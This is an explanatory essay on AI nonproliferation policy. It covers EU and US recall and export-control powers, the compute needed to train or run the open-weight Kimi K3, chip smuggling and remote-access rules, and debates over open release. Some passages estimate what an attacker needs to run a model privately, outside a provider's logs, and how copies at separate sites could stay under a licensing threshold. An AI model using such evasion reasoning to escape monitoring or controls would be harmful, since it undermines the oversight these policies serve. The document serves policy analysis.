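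Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission, where necessary and appropriate, to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, which roughly means a large-scale risk from the most capable models. It may start a dialogue with the provider before making a request. The article applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

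For a hosted model, this could work much as the American order did. The provider could close European accounts and block European connections within hours. The power covers only the European market, so the provider could keep serving the rest of the world, and some Europeans would get around the block with a VPN. Cutting off a region is easier than cutting off foreign nationals, since a provider can usually tell roughly where a connection comes from but not the user's nationality.

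The provider of an open-weight model could take down its own download page, stop selling access to the model, and ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove other copies. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the Act's definition of making a model available on the market, which covers commercial supply whether or not anyone pays. A company therefore can't escape the rule just by giving the weights away.

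But the Act defines recall only for AI systems, the products built on models, and that definition includes returning the system to its provider or disabling it. A provider cannot do either with weights on other people's computers. Article 93 also targets the provider and gives the Commission no direct power over anyone else who uploads another copy. The Commission could achieve much more by restricting an open-weight model before its release, if it had enough evidence by then.

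### When one fault reaches everyone

OpenAI used the same control to give everyone the faulty version of GPT-4o in two days and then to restore the old one for everyone. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, so a similar mistake would now reach more than twice as many people.

A company can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it to a small share of users first. If 1% of ChatGPT's users got the update, it would reach about 12 million people instead of 1.2 billion. A fault that affected one user in 100,000 would still produce about 120 cases in that group, but the company would have to recognise those cases as a fault. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group and took the users' approval as a good sign.

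On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update all at once instead of in stages. The update was a file of new instructions for recognising threats, which CrowdStrike regularly sends to the software that protects its customers' computers. The file required 21 inputs, but the program on the computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input from memory it was not allowed to access, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

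Many of the machines crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. A hosted model is easier to restore because its provider controls the servers. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases and gave customers more control over when they receive new files. But delaying an update leaves a computer exposed for longer, as happened with the unpatched computers that WannaCry infected.

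An order to shut down a model also affects all its users at once, even when the order is a mistake. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people and objects to recalling it over a narrow weakness. The company thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that businesses could lose service if they had built the models into their own software. They could switch to another model such as Claude Opus 4.8, though some would first have to check it against their own rules and contracts.

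Even without an update or an order, organisations that share a model may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 5% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the same person is about one in 10 trillion. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is 5%. The average number of wrong rejections is the same, but with a shared model the same people are rejected every time and can't get a loan from any of the ten.

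In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that sharing an algorithm can make everyone worse off. In their model, two firms choose between a shared hiring algorithm and their own less accurate judgement. Each firm may do better by adopting the algorithm, yet together they can hire worse candidates than if neither had used it, because they no longer have two independent opinions.

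Different AI systems make correlated but not identical errors. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found in 2022 that sharing training data reliably made different systems fail the same people more often. Sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it to each task. Buying from different companies helps less than one might expect. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options and the models chose at random among the wrong ones, the figure would be 33%. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

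An organisation that runs its own copy of an open-weight model is safe from a faulty update or a sudden shutdown by the developer. A hospital with its own copy of Kimi K3 could keep using it through an order like the one in June. But the hospital would also keep any flaw in the weights until it chose to replace them, and so would everyone else who had downloaded the same version.

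## Physical chokepoints that remain for AI

A hospital that downloads Kimi K3 no longer depends on the model's developer, but it still needs accelerators to run the model. The fifth premise of the argument against AI controls is that AI has no equivalent of fissile material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, disagrees and proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". The comparison fits training a leading model better than running one that somebody else has trained.

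### How an AI chip is made

Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon, and finer circuits need light with a shorter wavelength. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The machines make this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and they steer it with mirrors because a glass lens would absorb it. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China.

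Even with the right chipmaking machines, a factory has to complete hundreds of processing steps and end up with a high share of working chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The memory's speed matters because accelerators must reread the model's active weights for every token. Based on figures from AMD (2026), this is roughly 140 GB per token for Kimi K3. A desktop computer reads its memory at about 0.1 TB a second, so it would take 1.4 seconds per token even if the model fit in memory. Eight AMD MI355X accelerators can together read 64 TB a second, which in principle cuts the time to about 2 milliseconds.

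### Why chips are easier to govern than files

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

A large cluster is detectable because of its size and power use. It can fill a building the size of several football fields, and by Sastry and colleagues' figures, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. An operator might still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. An inspector who found the building wouldn't know from that alone what the chips were computing.

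Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can disconnect everyone else. They are also rival goods, since computing capacity in use by one person is unavailable to others, whereas model weights can be copied. Inspectors can count chips and look up the speed and memory of each type, but nobody has a good way to measure an engineer's talent. The concentrated supply chain makes chips easier to track and control, because a government can start its records at a few factories instead of searching thousands of offices.

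### Training and running a model

These properties are most useful for controlling training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of text. Suppose Moonshot trained Kimi K3, with its 104 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens:

*6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations*

A single H100 doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need almost 1,500 years to complete the training run. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 6,000 of them, and more for experiments. The number of tokens is an assumption, but even a run a tenth of the size would take about 600 accelerators to finish in the same time.

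Inference uses more computing power in total than training, because so many people use the models. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning work. But they say that running a single copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips.

### How many accelerators Kimi K3 needs

To run at full speed, Kimi K3 should have all 1.56 TB of its weights in accelerator memory at once. The weights alone would fill 19.5 accelerators of 80 GB each, so one copy needs at least 20, plus room for working memory. Servers usually hold eight accelerators, so in practice a copy needs three servers, or 24 accelerators. Newer accelerators have more memory, so a copy needs fewer of them.

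| Accelerator | Memory each | Number for one copy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 20 | Size of the weights alone |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 16 | A user's working installation |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 16 | Minimum given by the makers of vLLM |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 | Minimum given by the makers of vLLM |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 | AMD's working installation |

vLLM is a program for running large models. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model can "barely fit" in a server with eight B300s. Eight B200s hold 1.54 TB, just less than the weights, so that type takes two servers. Long conversations need extra room. AMD estimates that one conversation of a million tokens, the longest the model accepts, adds about 15 GB to each of the eight accelerators.

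Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators because it runs more efficiently when many accelerators share fast connections. A company with thousands of customers would want to follow this advice, but a person who only wants the model to work can ignore it.

The number of copies somebody can run is the number of accelerators they have divided by the number each copy needs. With 1,000 H200s, they can run 62 copies of Kimi K3, even if they have a million copies of the file.

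### Mass use and a single attack

The limit matters most to anyone who wants to serve many people. A user who installed Kimi K3 on 16 H200s reported on Hugging Face that it produced about 147 tokens a second in total while answering 54 requests at once, or 12.7 million tokens a day. At that rate, serving a million people 10,000 tokens each a day would take about 790 such installations, or 12,600 accelerators. A well-tuned service would need far fewer, because the user's total speed was still rising as requests increased, but even a tenth as many would be a large purchase. Moonshot itself ran short of capacity after 48 hours of heavy demand, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out*.

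Someone planning a single attack may need only one copy. When the same 16 accelerators handled one request at a time, they produced 16.8 tokens a second, or about 1.45 million a day. At $4 an hour per accelerator, renting them would cost $1,536 a day. Moonshot charges about $22 for the same amount of output, so the attacker would pay roughly 70 times as much to keep the requests out of a model provider's logs. A criminal group could afford that, though it would be expensive for a hobbyist. The two servers would draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as two or three home electric-car chargers, so nobody would find them by looking for unusual power use.

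Many attackers don't need a model this large. A fraudster can write convincing emails with one that runs on a laptop.

Limiting chips is more effective against an attack that needs many copies of a model running at once, such as a search for flaws in thousands of programs. It could also help enforce a treaty on AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that anyone who wanted to automate forbidden research would usually need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Inspectors who controlled the chips could therefore prevent this automation even after the weights had leaked.

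### Cheaper training and smaller models

The amount of hardware that a given ability requires keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance, *p*, with this formula:

*p = fₐ(fₕ(i))*

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing. The function *fₕ* gives the number of operations the money buys, and *fₐ* gives the performance a developer can get from those operations. Better chips improve *fₕ*, and better algorithms improve *fₐ*.

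This progress lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and it gives each developer better performance for the same money. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. The biggest spenders are therefore likely to reach a dangerous ability first, and smaller developers reach it later.

Pilz and colleagues cite findings that better algorithms halved the computing needed for an image-recognition task every nine months, and that accelerators doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. Together, these trends would halve training costs about every six and a half months. That fits one of their examples, a level of image recognition that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The table applies this rate to a model that costs $500 million to train today.

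| Developer's budget | Wait until the budget is enough |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 1.8 years |
| $5 million | 3.6 years |
| $500,000 | 5.4 years |

Language models may improve at a different pace from image recognition models. Moonshot AI claims that Kimi K3 uses computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That would almost match the gain from algorithms in image recognition, but it is the company's own figure.

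These waits are much longer than the roughly four months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. A group with $5 million doesn't have to wait three and a half years if a richer developer publishes an equivalent model. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the time before a dangerous ability spreads to build defences. They warn that this may not work in biotechnology, where attackers may keep an advantage even over defenders with a better model.

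Software techniques can also make a model run faster or on fewer accelerators. Running Kimi K3 on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, vLLM produced 118 tokens a second for a single user. Adding a small second model, which guesses several tokens ahead for Kimi K3 to check together, raised this to 370. Compression reduces both the size of the download and the number of accelerators needed. GrEarl's 0.93 TB version of Kimi K3 would fit on 12 accelerators with 80 GB each, though its answers are probably worse than the original's.

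Older models can run without accelerators. A post on DEV Community, a website for programmers, says a compressed version of Kimi K2.6 runs at about 10 tokens a second on a machine with 384 GB of ordinary memory, and that the hardware costs around $4,000. This is one blogger's estimate, and memory prices have been volatile. The uncompressed model scored about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. If the estimate is roughly right, controls on accelerators can't stop someone from privately running a model about a year behind the best.

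### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their shipments, and the estimate relies partly on press reports.

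Unlike leaked weights, smuggled chips can't be copied. But on the assumptions used earlier, 140,000 accelerators as fast as the H100 would be over 20 times the number needed to train a model like Kimi K3 in 90 days. They would help China less if smugglers had scattered them among hundreds of buyers, because training requires thousands of chips in one place or linked by very fast connections.

Enforcement has been slow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, for suspected smuggling. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026. Nvidia now says it will require some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips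 are.

Government-approved sales could put more chips in China than smuggling has. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, officials had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, more than six times the middle estimate of smuggling in 2024. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China.

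China also makes its own AI chips. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has no EUV machines and uses older ones that must print each fine layer in several passes, which raises costs and spoils more chips. In June 2025, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. That chip is somewhat slower than an H100 but has 128 GB of memory, so 16 of them could hold Kimi K3. If Huawei met its target, one year's production could run 37,500 copies.

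The EUV monopoly may not last either. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. People close to the project thought it might make them around 2030. Export controls have left China with fewer and slower chips than it wanted, but haven't stopped it from building leading open-weight models.

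### The US rule on renting chips abroad

A company can also use chips it doesn't possess by renting time on them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that American rules from October 2023 barred exporters from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rules did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips, and Chinese companies could apparently rent time there legally on chips they weren't allowed to buy.

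On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

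TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals the combined TPP of roughly 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

The rule can also cover chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission if it later starts to provide this kind of access. Operators that already provide it have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.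 Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies.

With 750 H200s, just below the threshold, a customer could still run 46 copies of Kimi K3, but training a model of that kind would take about two years instead of 90 days. The rule is therefore much better at slowing the training of leading models than at preventing misuse of finished ones. BIS counts data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads, which should cover a training run split between several sites. But separate copies of a finished model don't need to share work, so a customer might be able to run them at unconnected sites and stay below the threshold at each.

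The rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. It now maintains that its 2023 rule always prohibited these rentals.

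The same rule repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. The repeal removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight. The United States meanwhile extended its control over the machines that run those models.

### Chips compared with fissile material

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Use** | A bomb uses it up | One chip can do many tasks over several years |
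| **Civilian demand** | Mostly for uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb | Huge, and for the same chips that an attacker would use |
| **Ageing** | Usable for decades | Newer chips overtake it within a few years |
| **Accounting** | Often in liquids and powders, with measurement errors | Separate items that inspectors can count |
| **Detection at borders** | Gives off radiation | Looks like other electronics |
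| **Use from abroad** | Impossible | Possible over the internet |
| **Small amounts** | Too little for a bomb | Enough to run some capable models |

The clearest advantage of chips over nuclear material is that they can be counted exactly. A reprocessing plant can lose several kilograms of plutonium within its margin of error, but a full count of a data centre's 10,000 chips would show if even one was missing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a treaty under which every advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier and governments would report where each one was. Inspectors would look for large numbers of undeclared chips, not for every missing one. Border checks would help them less than they help nuclear inspectors because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, passive detectors can pick up nuclear material but not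 chips.

Strict controls on AI chips would harm civilian users much more than strict controls on highly enriched uranium do. Few businesses suffer if governments keep the uranium scarce, but hospitals, banks and universities use AI chips, as do the companies that defend them against hackers. A rule strict enough to keep 16 accelerators from every possible attacker would also burden many of these users.

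AI chips become outdated, which helps governments slow a rival that is trying to keep up with the best models. The rival has to keep buying new chips, so governments get another chance each year to stop the sale, whereas a stock of plutonium remains useful for decades. But this doesn't help if the danger comes from a particular model. Sixteen H200s that can run Kimi K3 today will still run it when they are too outdated for anyone to choose them for training.

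The fifth premise is false for training a leading model from scratch, which takes thousands of chips from a supply chain with very few suppliers. It is also false for serving a large model to millions of people. It is nearly true for a person who wants to run one copy of a published model and can rent two servers, and a laptop may be enough for smaller models.

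## What nonproliferation can mean for AI

People who agree that governments can control the training of a model far more easily than its use after publication still recommend very different policies, partly because they fear different things. Some fear that a hostile government will have the best model, and some fear that a criminal will have one that is good enough. Others worry more that a few companies will control everyone's access.

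### Controlling chips and training

The strictest proposals concentrate on chips because model weights are so hard to control. *Superintelligence Strategy* was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They want to keep the most dangerous AI abilities from terrorists, as governments already try to do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Under their plan, governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, while companies would guard their weights and build safeguards into their models. They accept that nobody can take back published weights, but they argue that chips are a scarce material that governments can control.

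Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think governments should be able to halt dangerous AI development. One of their fears is that developers will lose control of a system far more capable than people. This could happen with the developer's own copy even if terrorists never obtained the weights, so they outline controls on training, further training of finished models, and inference.

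The main difficulty is that training an equally capable model takes less and less computing. If better algorithms halve the requirement every nine months, as they did for image recognition, a training run that takes 6,000 H100 accelerators today would take 600 after two and a half years and 60 after five, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. A halt that also covered research on algorithms would slow this decline, but inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. Any halt would also need at least the United States and China to agree.

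### Testing models before release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a narrower programme in a company statement on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed such a ban because people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

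His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the models are open-weight. He thinks the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to China's army and security ministry. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop large-scale distillation of American models.

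Amodei's second fear is that people will misuse models or that models will have faulty aims of their own. He wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agrees that nobody can withdraw published weights and says they may carry a higher risk, but he wants tests to measure that risk.

Testing fails if one capable developer can publish a model without it. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Open-weight models are also harder to test than hosted ones because users can retrain them, so testers have to anticipate what retrained versions could do.

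Anthropic sells hosted models and competes with the companies that publish theirs, which is a reason to examine Amodei's proposals carefully. However, he opposes the ban that would have protected Anthropic most directly.

### Open release as a help to defenders

Amodei was replying to an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised it and that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argue that closed models are not safe just because they are closed, since thieves can steal them and outsiders can't see how they fail. They say that relying on a few such models weakens competition and creates single points of failure, while open weights let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. They also defend distillation as a widely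 used technique that policymakers should not confuse with misappropriation.

People who hold this view can accept that weights will spread and that nobody can recall them, because they think the spread does more good than harm. The June shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports the point about depending on a single provider.

Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The letter's argument is stronger for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can send a fix to millions of machines. But a researcher who finds a flaw in an open-weight model can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. Many signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on,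 and Amazon rents out computers to run them.

Open weights may matter most to countries that can't train their own models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with accelerators. Gomes expects that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering an alternative, users will turn to foreign hosted services or unsupervised channels. He would leave the weights open and build the checks into the chips, under an international body similar to the IAEA. This depends on checks that a chip's owner can't bypass, and the chips already in use would not have them.

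### Preparing before an ability spreads

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2025 essay that nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse. The first developer to reach a new ability needs enormous resources, but the cost then falls and others follow. To stop them indefinitely, governments would have to control more and more ordinary computing. Toner proposes using the interval before an ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare. Governments could screen DNA orders, for example, and software companies could fix flaws.

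Toner accepts that dangerous abilities will eventually spread but does not think this makes policy useless. The strongest reason to doubt that policy can help is that governments may be too slow. The DNA-screening policy that President Trump ordered in May 2025 takes full effect only in October 2027, whereas open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only a few months. A government that waits for a dangerous ability to appear will often act only after open-weight models have it too, so it would have to start on the slowest defences before it knew exactly what it was defending against.

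### Resilience in place of restriction

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider any interval less important. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread and costs are falling, and that it could make society more fragile by concentrating AI in a few companies.

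They prefer resilience, meaning defences that reduce harm whichever model an attacker uses. A request to a model for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. An email filter or a browser warning can catch the fraud later, and works equally well if the fraudster used an open-weight model.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing in the magazine AI Frontiers in 2025, object to comparing AI to nuclear weapons at all. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and favour rules for particular uses over a single regime for all of AI.

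Resilience suits harms that people can survive and learn from. A defence that stops most attempts at fraud prevents most of the damage, as with laws against file sharing, but stopping most biological attacks may not be enough when a single success could start a pandemic. People who fear biological attacks are therefore less willing to rely on resilience alone, while people who mainly expect fraud and ordinary hacking see little reason to restrict models.

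### Whom withholding delays

If a developer withholds a model, it may delay defenders more than attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studies this with a mathematical model. A developer has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it can choose among four policies:

- keep the model hosted
- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later
- publish it at once with safeguards
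- publish it at once with few restrictions

If the developer keeps the model hosted, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil the model or use a competitor's. Each group has a constant rate of success, λ, so the chance that it has found a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λt). Immediate release raises that chance to 100%. If *q* is how useful the AI model is to the group, release therefore adds this much to its expected capability at time *t*:

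*q × e^(−λt)*

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey also considers opportunistic attackers, who have almost no means of finding a substitute. Those rates give the following figures after one year.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Increase from immediate release |
|---|---|---|
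| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | About 100 percentage points |

In this example, release adds more capability for defenders than for sophisticated attackers, but it adds the most for opportunistic attackers. The comparison between defenders and sophisticated attackers also depends on which group finds substitutes faster. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, and release adds about 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders.

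Giving defenders the model first helps only if they put it to use before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If defenders deploy it at rate μ and the head start lasts *T* years, the chance of this is:

*[μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T)]*

Here λ is the attackers' rate. In the baseline, μ is 2.5 a year, so a one-year head start has a 70% chance of working. If μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, the chance falls to 11%, and even an unlimited head start wouldn't raise it much.

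To rank the four policies, Commey also counts the wider benefits of access, opportunistic misuse and the lasting harm of being unable to recall copies. In the baseline, a head start of 1.72 years followed by publication ranks first, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. Commey then tests 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

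| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then publication | 31.3% |
| Hosted only | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with few restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares come from illustrative inputs, so they are not probabilities. With a wider range of inputs, keeping the model hosted is best in 32.3% of cases and release with safeguards in 33.4%. The analysis also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, when a company such as Moonshot publishes a comparable model, both groups get it on the same day, which narrows the difference between them. The paper is therefore more useful as a list of what governments need to measure than as an argument for any of the four policies.

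### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On the assumptions used earlier, that is about five times the computing used to train Kimi K3. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most foreign countries. The rule did not cover open-weight models.

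The control never had much effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and its remote-access rule formally removed the export category for weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). National Law Review notes that BIS also removed a related provision that had extended the control to some models produced abroad.

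Leaving out open-weight models followed a general principle of American export law, which exempts most technology and software once someone has published it for anyone to use and share. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign customer but not to post them for everyone. The government could change this for dangerous models, as it did when it required a licence to post files for making guns online. But an American licence requirement would not have stopped Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing Kimi K3.

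In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required an export licence for access to a hosted model. According to Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, BIS sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, because American law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export.

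Export controls are hard to apply to a hosted model because its users receive answers, not the weights, and BIS had previously treated the sale of computing capacity as a service outside its rules. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says the letter reportedly relied on the main export-control statute and on controls against military-intelligence uses. Those controls fit a customer who works for a foreign spy agency much better than they fit every foreign user. The government never published the letter in the Federal Register, its official journal, so other companies can't easily tell when they might receive a similar one.

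Even if the government has this power, using it may drive customers away. At the G7 summit in June, France's President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if their government could switch off access overnight. By mid-2026, Chinese models were processing about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, according to National Law Review.

### Whether weights are protected speech

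Requiring a licence to publish weights might violate the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. The reasoning in Bernstein, a withdrawn decision on encryption source code, applies poorly to weights because nobody can read them as programmers read code, although researchers do publish and study them.

In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the ban on publishing DeCSS, the program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that computer code is speech but said the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Governments can justify that kind of rule more easily than one aimed at ideas. A court could take the same view of a rule against weights that help people make biological weapons, even if it decided that weights are speech.

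In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that the question is unsettled and that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. The Supreme Court listed some in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. A censor had to decide quickly, and to block a film it had to go to court and prove its case. The court then had to rule promptly. A secret letter to a single company would fall far short of that standard, but a system that met it could still delay a release while experts tested the model.

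### US policy by December 2026

The American government has repeatedly considered restricting open-weight models but has so far not done so. In 2024 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, recommended collecting evidence and comparing it with set thresholds to decide when the risks would justify a change of policy. After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*.

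In August the White House completed a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* says the government did not plan to publish the details, but that the system apparently leaves out open-weight models. *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* (Park, 2026) reports the same exclusion and says that developers of closed models face a 30-day review. If these reports are right, the system covers only models that their providers can still fix after release.

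After the repeal in November, the United States no longer had an export category for model weights, but industry was still worried about new restrictions. On 2 December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to protect access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs.

China may restrict its own models first. According to Trivium China, Chinese regulators reportedly held talks in July with companies including Alibaba about limiting the transfer of weights abroad. After China proposed new export controls in the autumn, Thorbecke judged in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that China was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so. Cutting it off would reduce the number of new open-weight models, but the copies of Kimi K3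 already abroad would stay there.

### Prevent, delay, limit or prepare

People use "nonproliferation" for at least three objectives: preventing an ability from spreading, delaying its spread, and limiting the number of people who use it. Critics such as Toner propose preparing for the spread instead.

| Objective | Measures that might achieve it | What would defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent any outsider from getting an ability | A halt to training, or lasting secrecy | One theft or one publication |
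| Delay the spread | Chip controls, better security, later release | Cheaper training, or a rival that publishes |
| Limit the number of users | Rules for hosting companies and large data centres | A harm that needs only one user |
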